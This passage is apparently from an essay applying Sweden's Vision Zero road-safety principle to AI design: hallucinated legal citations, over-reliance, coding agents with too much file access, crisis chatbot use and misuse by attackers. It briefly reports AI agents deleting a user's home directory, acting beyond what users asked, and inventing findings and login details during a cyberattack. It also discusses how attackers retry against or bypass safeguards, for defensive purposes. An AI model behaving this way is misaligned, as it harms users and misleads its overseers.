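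Suppose that a certain kind of AI disaster has the same probability *p* every year, and that years are independent. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)^10, which is about 5 per cent if *p* is 26 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore not rule out an annual risk of one in four at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The problem is worse for AI because developers release new models every few months, and a good record for an old model may not apply to its successor.

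Developers therefore have to measure things that come before a disaster, as Sweden does when it tracks traffic speeds and median barriers. They can test how often a model helps with dangerous requests, pay outsiders to attack its safeguards, and study near misses. Anthropic had rated the risk that a misaligned model would cause catastrophic harm as "very low". In 2026 it raised that rating to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, although no catastrophe had occurred.

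These measures have the weakness that worried Dekker, because the developer usually runs the tests, grades the answers and decides what to publish. A company that had promised zero incidents, or paid its managers for achieving it, would have had a strong reason not to disclose such misbehaviour.

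## Which mistakes do AI users predictably make, and can design prevent them?

Vision Zero's principle should fit AI best where users mean no harm. Such users often trust wrong answers. They also give more access than a task needs to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do things such as edit files or send email. Some people rely on a chatbot in a personal crisis when they need another person. Designers can address all of these mistakes, but general warnings, the remedy they choose most often, are among the weakest.

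### Invented court cases

The best count of people trusting wrong answers comes from the courts. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as *hallucinations*, and these can include citations of court cases that never happened. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the best-known example, from 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts then issued orders about the use of AI, and lawyers could take courses on using it ethically. The problem persisted anyway, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

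The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

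The quarterly numbers have fallen this year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Some of the fall may disappear, because Charlotin apparently keeps finding older cases. Besides the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database now has 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than it held last December. The latest quarters will probably grow too.

Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts overall. He may be right, since 2,334 is a small number for courts in dozens of countries over several years. But the database leaves out every invented case that no judge noticed. Scientific papers are easier to check in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones.

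Charlotin attributes this year's decline mostly to better models and tools. If that is right, design achieved what warnings had not. But newer models are not always better. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The GPT-4o models invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5, but the rate rose again with the later GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57 per cent of its citations.

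A legal product could catch invented cases by looking up every citation before the user sees it, but a simple lookup would not catch a real case that is misdescribed. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own rules on AI and over 200 trained staff. When he learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed real cases.

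### Why people believe wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that help explain why warnings have so little effect. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

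With this feedback, people adopted an always-right model's answers 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong model's answers 21 per cent of the time. Without it, the figures were 38 per cent for the always-right model and 48 per cent for the always-wrong one. The instructions had told them that the adviser might be wrong and to think critically.

These percentages probably don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose difficult questions and told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The importance of feedback is more likely to carry over. A driver who pulls out too early hears a horn, but someone who takes bad advice about a diet or a career may not find out for years. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are less able to notice a mistake.

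Even immediate feedback did not fully protect people. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the always-wrong model gave four bad answers in a row, and participants saw each one corrected. On a fifth question, chosen because they had been unsure about it, 61 per cent still switched to the model's answer, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance.

Expertise and training help less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients.

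The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores average all six patients, but only three had planted errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. The doctors did not have to use the advice, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is hard to argue that these doctors only needed to be told that AI makes mistakes.

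### Guessing as a design choice

A developer can reduce a model's wrong answers by increasing the number of questions it can answer correctly, or by making it respond "I don't know" more often instead of guessing. The second change can prevent many wrong answers even without the first.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *a* of all questions and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest. The share of its answers that are wrong is then

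(1 − *a*)*g* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*).

The table below applies this formula to three imaginary models, each of which knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions.

| Imaginary model | Guesses when it does not know | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses often | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses sometimes | 25% | 14% |
| Guesses rarely | 5% | 3% |

A user who sees only a fluent answer cannot easily tell whether it is a guess, but developers have at least some control over how often a model guesses. They decide whether training rewards a model for saying "I don't know". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes research by Farquhar and colleagues, which found that hallucinations cluster where a model's knowledge runs out and introduced a way to detect them without an outside database. A developer could use such a method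 to make a model withhold doubtful answers, although a model that rarely guesses may also withhold some answers it would have got right.

### Helping people to check

Designers can also change how a model presents its answers, but the results are mixed. Research summarised in *Is That Clear? (2026)* found that people relied less on an answer when the model expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". Other ways of showing doubt can backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Another format in the same experiment led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty.

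Adding sources can help people reject wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* cites evidence that sources can increase trust even when they support the answer only weakly. Explanations are riskier than sources because they tend to make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

A stronger remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog (2026)* summarises research in which such checks reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. However, three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Users also tend to dislike these checks, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out.

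A remedy for over-reliance can also reduce trust in good and bad answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues review a randomised experiment in which Bo and colleagues compared three remedies among 400 participants: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

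*AI Watchdog* also summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Designers should therefore make checking easy, for example by linking a claim about a child's medicine to the exact line of the official leaflet. A link to a 40-page document would satisfy a rule that requires sources, but few parents would read it.

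### Agents with too much access

An agent's mistake may cause harm before anyone has read an answer. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused, or could have misused, their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harms could not be fully undone.

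Nobody knows how common such accidents are per hour of use, because the reports come from people who had something to complain about. The reports are more informative about causes, including two that developers can address. The model's mistakes contributed to the accidents in 168 of the 290 reports. Failures in the surrounding software, which carries out the model's commands and is supposed to block dangerous ones, contributed in 218.

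The usual safeguard is to have the agent ask the user before it acts. But an agent may perform hundreds of operations in one session, and people soon approve requests without reading them or turn the requests off. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval (2026)* cites usage data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. For some of them, interrupting may be a better way to supervise than answering every request.

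*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the confirmation step directly. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

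The people who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points below those who decided case by case and 14.5 points below the automatic reviewer. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then usually said yes when the agent asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

The 35 members of this group had four rules each and faced 245 unrequested actions in total. About 60 per cent therefore went ahead, which implies that roughly 40 per cent did so even when people judged every action separately. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, and no real money was at stake. Still, a confirmation step that lets through four in ten unrequested actions is a poor final safeguard.

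Zhong and colleagues propose a system, YoloFS, that is closer to a cable barrier. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and it lets the agent undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

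An agent using YoloFS can still make a mistake, but users can undo its changes to files. Undoing cannot make a leaked password secret again, so for secrets, payments and messages, designers have to limit access before the agent starts. Those limits are not enough on their own, because some agents do more than their users asked without exceeding their access.

### Leaning on a chatbot in a crisis

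Emotional reliance is harder to count, and it isn't always a mistake. Someone who is frightened at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. It becomes a mistake when people depend on a chatbot for what only other people can do, such as noticing that a friend has gone quiet and going to see them.

It is unclear how many people turn to a chatbot in a crisis, but even a tiny share of users would be many people. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in 100,000 of them turned to a chatbot in a crisis in a given week, that would be at least 7,000 people.

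Designers influence what users expect from a chatbot and how it responds to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute (2025)* found that calling a model a companion changes what kind of mind people think it has. A company that advertises a friend should therefore expect some customers to treat its product as one. The company can also decide whether the chatbot encourages users to contact other people and whether it tries to prolong a conversation that someone wants to end.

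Standing instructions clearly helped in Anthropic's simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, which suggests that some improvements are easy to make. But simulated conversations can't show whether a real person would be safer afterwards. The evidence for a remedy is weaker here than for lost files, although the possible harm is much worse, as lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths show.

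### Does a warning discharge the designer's duty?

Chatbots commonly carry a small-print warning to check important information. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.3 per cent of the time without the warning and 15.9 per cent of the time with a prominent one.

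The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The students were also unusually sceptical, giving the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier studies, so the warning had little over-reliance to reduce. If people already ignore much good advice, a general warning could do harm by making them more suspicious of all advice.

Specific information seems to work better than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the research they reviewed. But descriptions of where a particular system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Such descriptions are like a road sign just before a sharp bend, rather than a campaign that tells people to drive carefully.

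The American engineer Nancy Leveson drew similar conclusions from decades of accidents in systems that software partly controlled. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The most relevant is that an operator's error is a product of the environment in which it occurs, so reducing errors requires changing that environment.

Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the design let the Tesla's driver stop paying attention for long periods, contrary to the company's warnings.

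Leveson also argues that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary sources, so a developer that tested only the model would have missed nearly all of the problem.

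Dobbe also warns that human oversight can become a rubber stamp, so that the person overseeing the system takes the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. The approval requests in Yan's experiment carry this risk. The log would record that the user agreed to 133 unrequested actions, and a company could cite it after an accident.

System safety does not transfer perfectly to general-purpose AI because it developed around machines such as aircraft, which have trained operators and a known purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, so the lessons of system safety are easier to apply to a particular product, such as a coding agent or a medical chatbot, than to the underlying model.

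A warning should count as fulfilling the designer's duty only if there is good reason to think it changes what people do, and if no affordable design change would protect them better. Campaigns and laws made driving safer, so education about AI may well help too. But about half of Swedish drivers exceeded the speed limit even though they could all read it. A developer that relies on small print it knows most users ignore is much like a road authority that puts up another sign instead of redesigning the junction.

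### What users still owe

The case for the user's duty is strongest for professionals. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and charges clients for this kind of care. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat invented citations as failures of professional verification, not as excusable faults in a tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist. Rules like this are fair because a lawyer who skips the check saves time but burdens the judge and the client.

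Users also know things that developers don't. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a pharmacologist, a novelist or a frightened parent. One model serves all of them, and a check that protects the parent may only slow down the pharmacologist. The user often knows how much depends on the answer, so it makes sense to expect users to check it more carefully before giving a child medicine than before settling a bet.

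But Hicks points out that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer. They have less training than lawyers and may not know where to look up a case. Paying for a specialised product doesn't remove the problem. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that drew on real databases still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

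The lawyer's duty to check does not reduce the developer's task, just as a safer road does not excuse careless driving. But that duty does affect which design is reasonable. A company that sells only to law firms can assume some skill and offer fast checking tools, while one that offers a chatbot to everyone has to design for the person least able to notice a mistake, at least where a mistake could be serious.

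### Do the four conditions hold?

All three kinds of mistake are predictable, but how often users make them is much less certain, because companies hold most of the records of what users do. Road authorities can count deaths, but a developer may never learn that a parent acted on a wrong dose. So before designers choose a remedy, they need to find out how often their users come to harm.

Designers have the most control over an agent's access to files, where they can make many mistakes reversible, and less control over what people believe. A developer can make a model guess less and make its claims easier to check, but cannot ensure that a tired doctor checks them.

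Many of the remedies seem to impose little burden. Looking up a citation automatically takes little effort, and YoloFS reduced interruptions without lowering the success rate. Forced checks, however, take time and try users' patience on every question, so they are worth having for a prescription but not for a recipe.

The condition of grave harm excludes many mistakes. An invented citation usually leads to a warning or a fine, which is comparable to a crash that only dents a car. Sometimes the harm is greater. In May 2026, according to Charlotin's database, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case because a prosecutor and a judge had relied on invented and misrepresented cases. A developer cannot tell in advance which invented citations will do serious harm, so it has good reason to check every citation.

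## Does the principle cover people who mean to do harm?

Vision Zero covers people who knowingly break the rules, such as drunk drivers, because its third step extends to people who lack "acceptance" of them. Attackers, who want to cause harm, are a harder case. Sweden has considered design remedies for both.

### Stopping drunk drivers by design

An alcohol interlock measures the alcohol on a driver's breath and keeps the car from starting if the level is too high. In *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist argue that all cars should have one if the device becomes cheap and convenient enough. They first point out that punishment has limited effect. Sweden lowered its legal limit from 0.5 to 0.2 grams per litre of blood without any measurable effect on behaviour, and the people most likely to drive very drunk respond least to threats and campaigns.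 In 2004 drunk drivers still caused about 108 deaths in Sweden, more than a fifth of all road deaths there. They conclude that when many people fail in the same way and punishment does not stop them, the best remedy is to change the circumstances in which they choose.

This need not make the driver less responsible, because one party can take on responsibility without reducing another's. Nihlén Fahlquist and Grill (2012), in *Risker, ansvar och rattfylleri*, compare this to two parents, who each have full responsibility for their child, not half.

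Cost is a bigger problem. A government commission estimated that interlocks in all Swedish cars would cost 14 billion kronor a year, about a third of it for the inconvenience of using them. It put the yearly harm from drunk driving at about 7 billion, including 5.5 billion for human suffering. On those figures, interlocks would have cost twice as much as the harm even if they had prevented all of it. The road agency expected the technology to become cheaper, and the commission also hoped for health benefits from earlier detection of alcoholism. One Swedish government announced that all new cars would have interlocks by 2012, but its successor dropped the plan.

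Fitting interlocks only for convicted drunk drivers costs far less than fitting them for all drivers, and it works fairly well while the device is in the car. Several studies found that drivers tended to go back to driving drunk once it was removed. This is a good reason to leave the interlock in, since it prevented the offence without changing the driver.

Drunk driving has something in common with ordinary error. The American philosopher Douglas Husak points out that people mostly drive drunk for the same reason they drive sober, to get somewhere. A driver whose alcohol interlock stops the car from starting can take a taxi home, so few will try hard to defeat it. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist accept that skilled people will always find ways round the interlock, but think this is not a serious problem as long as few do. That seems right for drunk driving, since if 2 per cent of drunk drivers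 cheat the interlock, it still stops the other 98 per cent.

Speed limiters work on the same assumption. Lindgren, Bårdén and colleagues (2024), in *Digitala hastighetshinder*, describe a trial in which 34 timber lorries automatically kept to a set speed in digitally marked zones as they passed through villages in northern Sweden. Small reductions in speed matter because about nine in ten pedestrians survive being hit by a car at 30 km/h, but only two in ten at 50 km/h. Three-quarters of the drivers were willing to keep using the system. But they could override it by pressing hard on the accelerator. This is sensible because a driver may suddenly need power, but it means the system can't stop a driver who wants to hit somebody from speeding up.

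### Geofencing after the Stockholm attack

On 7 April 2017 a man drove a hijacked lorry into people on Drottninggatan, a shopping street in Stockholm, and then into a department store. The Swedish police authority treated it as a terrorist attack (Polismyndigheten, 2017). *Sweden's solution to vehicle rampage attacks* (Davies, 2018) reports that five people died. Within six weeks the vehicle makers Scania, AB Volvo and Volvo Cars had agreed with Stockholm, Gothenburg and the national transport administration to demonstrate *geofencing*. This means marking an area on a digital map and setting rules for connected vehicles inside it, such as a maximum speed or a ban on entry.

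The government commissioned geofencing trials that September. The text of the decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag att genomföra test- och demonstrationsprojekt med geostaket i urbana miljöer* (2017), gives mostly other reasons, including emissions, noise and the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, and only one sentence mentions preventing people from hijacking heavy vehicles for terrorist attacks. But the Swedish Transport Administration's *Geofencing* confirms that the assignment was connected with the attack.

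In a 2018 demonstration of geofencing, a bus could not go faster than 20 km/h however hard the driver pressed the accelerator. Maria Krafft, the agency's traffic safety director, thought it quite possible that geofencing would be used in quite a few places within ten years. She later expected it in many places in Sweden within five years, according to Volvo Buses' *Sweden is showing the way to smarter urban zones*.

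The plan that followed in December 2018 aimed first at helping drivers comply with rules on speed, pollution and access. Andersson, Herslöf and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Urban Traffic Zones*, describe three demonstrations:

- On Hornsgatan in Stockholm, delivery vehicles slowed down when many pedestrians were about.
- Elsewhere in the city, a concrete lorry could carry a heavier load than normal because geofencing kept its speed low.
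- At the exit of a building site in Gothenburg, sensors warned cyclists and lorry drivers of each other.

The technology mostly worked, and Andersson and colleagues thought the remaining obstacles were rules, common standards and data sharing. *Geofencing to Accelerate Digital Transitions in Cities* reports that Gothenburg also tried a speed-assistance system around schools, using 20 vehicles employed on public contracts. But Lindkvist and Govik (2024) found in *Micro-meso-macro assessment of drivers and barriers to implementing geofencing for sustainable transport* that geofencing was still mostly confined to small pilots and demonstrations.

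A terrorist attack gave geofencing urgency, but it became a tool for drivers who were willing to obey, and none of these trials involved a driver who was trying to defeat the system. Lindgren and colleagues acknowledge that geofencing cannot yet reach every vehicle on a road, because many lack the necessary connection, so an attacker could use one of those. The transport administration says that preventing attacks would also take several other measures.

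That may still have been a good use of the money. In 2017 accidents killed about fifty times as many people on Swedish roads as the attack did, and lower speeds would have saved some of them. But the trials provide almost no evidence that designers can stop a determined attacker in this way.

### How Sweden counts deliberate deaths

Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2017* (2018) reports 252 road deaths in 2017, which was then the lowest number in modern times. It lists another 29 deaths as suicides, and a footnote explains that this category also includes murder and terrorist crimes. The five people killed in the lorry attack on Drottninggatan that year were presumably among the 29, and so were not counted in the 252. *Sweden's deadly violence stats for 2017* (Roden, 2018) reports 113 cases of lethal violence that year, the most since the yearly reports began in 2002, partly because of the attack.

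Swedish practice is inconsistent about whether Vision Zero applies to deliberate deaths. Suicides do not count towards the national target of at most 133 road deaths in 2030, but Hurtig and colleagues describe a separate target for reducing them, with design measures such as barriers on high bridges and along busy roads near towns. On the railways, suicides count towards the main target, according to Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026). If intent put a death outside the designers' task, railway suicides would be excluded too, so the road exclusion looks more like a decision about what to count than a limit on that task.

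Some evidence also suggests that design can prevent deliberate deaths. *Suicid i vägtrafik*, a fact sheet from NASP, Sweden's national centre for suicide research, counts about 28 road suicides a year between 2010 and 2023. The number stayed flat from 2012, while accidental deaths fell by about 2.5 per cent a year. But suicides among drivers were rare on roads that separate oncoming traffic, even compared with accidental deaths there. The researchers think such roads probably prevent some suicides, but they want before-and-after studies because some of the deaths may move to other roads.

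These separated roads also protect other people, since road suicides between 2010 and 2022 killed five others and seriously injured 16. A barrier built for drivers who fall asleep seems to help against some deliberate acts. But suicide is very different from an attack, and Hurtig and colleagues list no target or design measure for attacks.

### Does a deliberate act break the chain?

The best-known argument for not holding designers responsible for harm that users cause maliciously comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they imagine a smoker who drops a lit cigarette and sets some bracken alight. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They argue that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, because we normally stop tracing a harm back through its causes when we reach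 a free, deliberate and informed act.

If a gust of wind had revived the flames instead, most people would say that the smoker burned down the forest. A driver's error is more like the wind than like the stranger. This would explain why it seems natural to blame the design of the road when a driver makes an error, and much less natural to blame the maker of a lorry when a driver uses it to commit murder.

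Joel Feinberg replied in 1970 that a voluntary act is less likely to break the causal connection the more we could have expected it. Hart and Honoré themselves allow exceptions where someone was supposed to guard against the act. If a decorator goes out and leaves a client's front door unlocked, and a thief walks in, the decorator bears some responsibility even though the thief acted freely.

Their doctrine is about who caused a past harm, while Vision Zero is about who should prevent the next one. A bank guard's job is to deal with other people's free and deliberate acts, and a robbery doesn't show that the guard had no such job. Similarly, an attacker can be the sole cause of a death, in the ordinary sense, while a designer still has the task of making another attack harder. The doctrine matters more for blame, and courts use their own versions of it to decide liability.

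But foreseeing a crime cannot be enough to oblige a supplier to act. Kitchen knife makers can predict that a few customers will stab someone, and there is very little they should do about it. What distinguishes them from suppliers who should do something?

### Locks, guns and fertiliser

A designer's responsibility doesn't end wherever someone else acts freely. Locks are made to resist deliberate acts, and a lock that fails to do so can be badly designed. Nobody expects a lock to stop every burglar, but the maker owes customers one that withstands the burglars they are likely to face, and an honest account of how much protection it gives.

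Gun sellers supply the attacker rather than the victim. Nihlén Fahlquist and Grill observe that keeping a gun at home harms nobody in itself, but states still regulate guns strictly because more guns in circulation inevitably mean more crimes and accidents. A seller's responsibility also depends on what he knows about the customer. A shopkeeper who hears a man threaten his wife and then sells him a pistol has failed in an obvious task, even though only the man decides whether to shoot. If the shopkeeper made the proper checks and saw nothing suspicious, he has done what could reasonably be expected.

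Chemical suppliers are the closest comparison to AI developers, because almost all their customers are honest. Farmers need fertiliser, but some kinds can be made into explosives. The European Union restricts sales of certain chemicals to the public and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Such rules inconvenience few people, but they can fail. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 had registered a farming business, which helped him buy fertiliser without attracting attention.

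These cases suggest that the four conditions for user error also apply to deliberate harm. The misuse must be predictable and grave, and the supplier must have some control over it and an affordable remedy. When the user is malicious, it also matters how much the product adds to the harm they could have done without it. A kitchen knife adds almost nothing because every home already has one, and its maker cannot tell which buyers intend murder. A rare and dangerous chemical adds a great deal, and its seller can ask buyers why they want it.

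### What is known about AI misuse

The evidence varies between fraud, cyberattacks and biology. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent. Individual cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious such misuse is. For cyberattacks, the evidence comes largely from AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use the companies' tools. For biological weapons, the concern is based on tests of the models. Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

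Companies can report only the misuse they notice, and they choose what to publish. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only a few of the attempts succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, which hindered the attackers.

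OpenAI's October 2025 report was more reassuring. It found that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, rather than gaining new abilities from OpenAI's models. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. Stricter refusals could take help away from those potential victims. However, both reports describe models that are now more than a year old, and today's models can do much more.

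### How much does the model add?

Swindlers could write to pensioners long before language models existed. A model mostly increases how much one swindler can do, since one person can now write fluent messages in many languages and keep up far more conversations at once. This can do great harm even if no single message is better than one a skilled swindler would write.

AI can add more to an attacker's abilities in cybersecurity. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced a model in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Very few criminals could do that unaided, so OpenAI's finding about old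 methods may already be out of date. Anthropic offered only a restricted preview and did not plan a general release.

For biology, the most informative test compares people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. The research organisation Active Site ran such a test in mid-2025 with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help somewhat with several individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and it provides little evidence about experts or newer models.

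Disputes about how much capability a model adds can quickly affect who can use it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because the safeguards could be bypassed to get a model to find software flaws. It replied that the flaws looked relatively simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the directive on 30 June after its own researchers had tested the safeguards.

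Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for such discoveries. A way around the safeguards scores zero if a publicly available tool would give an equivalent result in reasonable time and without extra expertise. This is the right comparison, but a developer has an interest in finding that its product added nothing, so someone else should check the scores.

### Attackers adapt

A driver who falls asleep does not go looking for the gap in the barrier. People who make mistakes keep making roughly the same ones after the designer has acted, so a safeguard that catches 99 per cent of them prevents about 99 per cent of the harm. An attacker who fails can try something else. If a safeguard stops each attempt with probability *c*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

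1 − *c*^*n*.

If *c* is 99 per cent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could well be higher, because attackers learn from their failures. Developers should plan for somebody getting round the safeguards on their AI models.

Monitoring for repeated failures can greatly strengthen a safeguard that looks weak against a patient attacker. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of success with that account and would need 20 accounts to make 100 attempts.

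Attackers can also move to a weaker product. If a share *d* of the people who are blocked go elsewhere, and each does a share *e* of the intended harm there, the safeguard prevents only

1 − *de*

of the harm it blocked. Suppose that 80 per cent of blocked swindlers switch to another model and do half as much damage with it. The safeguard then prevents 60 per cent of the harm. If all of them switch to an equally good model, it prevents nothing.

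Displacement is usually far from complete in ordinary crime. The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures in 2009. They found displacement in about a quarter of the observations. In about as many, crime also fell outside the area or target the measure was meant to protect. Switching to another AI model is probably easier than finding another unguarded warehouse, so I expect more displacement with AI misuse.

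Developers sometimes argue that a safeguard is pointless because a rival would supply the same help. Every developer could say this, and then none would be responsible for preventing the harm. The argument is stronger when a comparable tool is already freely available and cannot be withdrawn. Even then, a developer whose model is clearly ahead of the rest can restrict it to give software makers time to fix flaws before weaker models become able to find them.

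### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a developer can do about an attacker depends largely on how it releases the model. A *hosted* model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, and customers send their requests there. An *open-weight* model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and change.

| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
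|---|---|---|
| Notice suspicious use | Yes, within the limits of privacy | No, once someone runs their own copy |
| Close an attacker's account | Yes | No |
| Strengthen safeguards after release | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in new versions, which attackers can ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No, because copies remain |

The developer of a hosted model can have complete control over it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer. If they had been open-weight models, Anthropic could have removed the files from its own website, but anyone who already had copies could have kept using them. Users can also remove many of the safeguards that a developer trains into an open-weight model.

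Control is therefore a poor argument for treating all developers alike. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls an AI system, and has enough influence and foresight to anticipate its behaviour, should have the duty to assess its abilities. For misuse, this gives the developer of a hosted model a continuing task, much like a chemical supplier's duty to monitor orders. If another company hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it, that company can watch for attackers and close their accounts, so it is responsible for that part of the task.

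The developer of an open-weight model still has work to do, but nearly all of it comes before release. It has to test how much the model could help an attacker who has removed the safeguards, and compare that with the help already available from other tools. Most models may add very little, and open weights have benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study it directly. If the tests show that a model would give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer should not release the weights, because it could not correct the mistake afterwards.

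## Who counts as the system designer of a general-purpose AI?

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much of a medicine to give a baby, and the answer is ten times too high. The pharmacy chose the chatbot and put its name on it, but bought it from a software firm. That firm had adapted a model that a second company trained and a third runs on its computers. Under the Swedish definition, all four would be system designers, and that breadth was one reason Sweden failed to turn the designers' responsibility into law. For AI, it is more useful to work out what each one should do.

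### The chain from data to user

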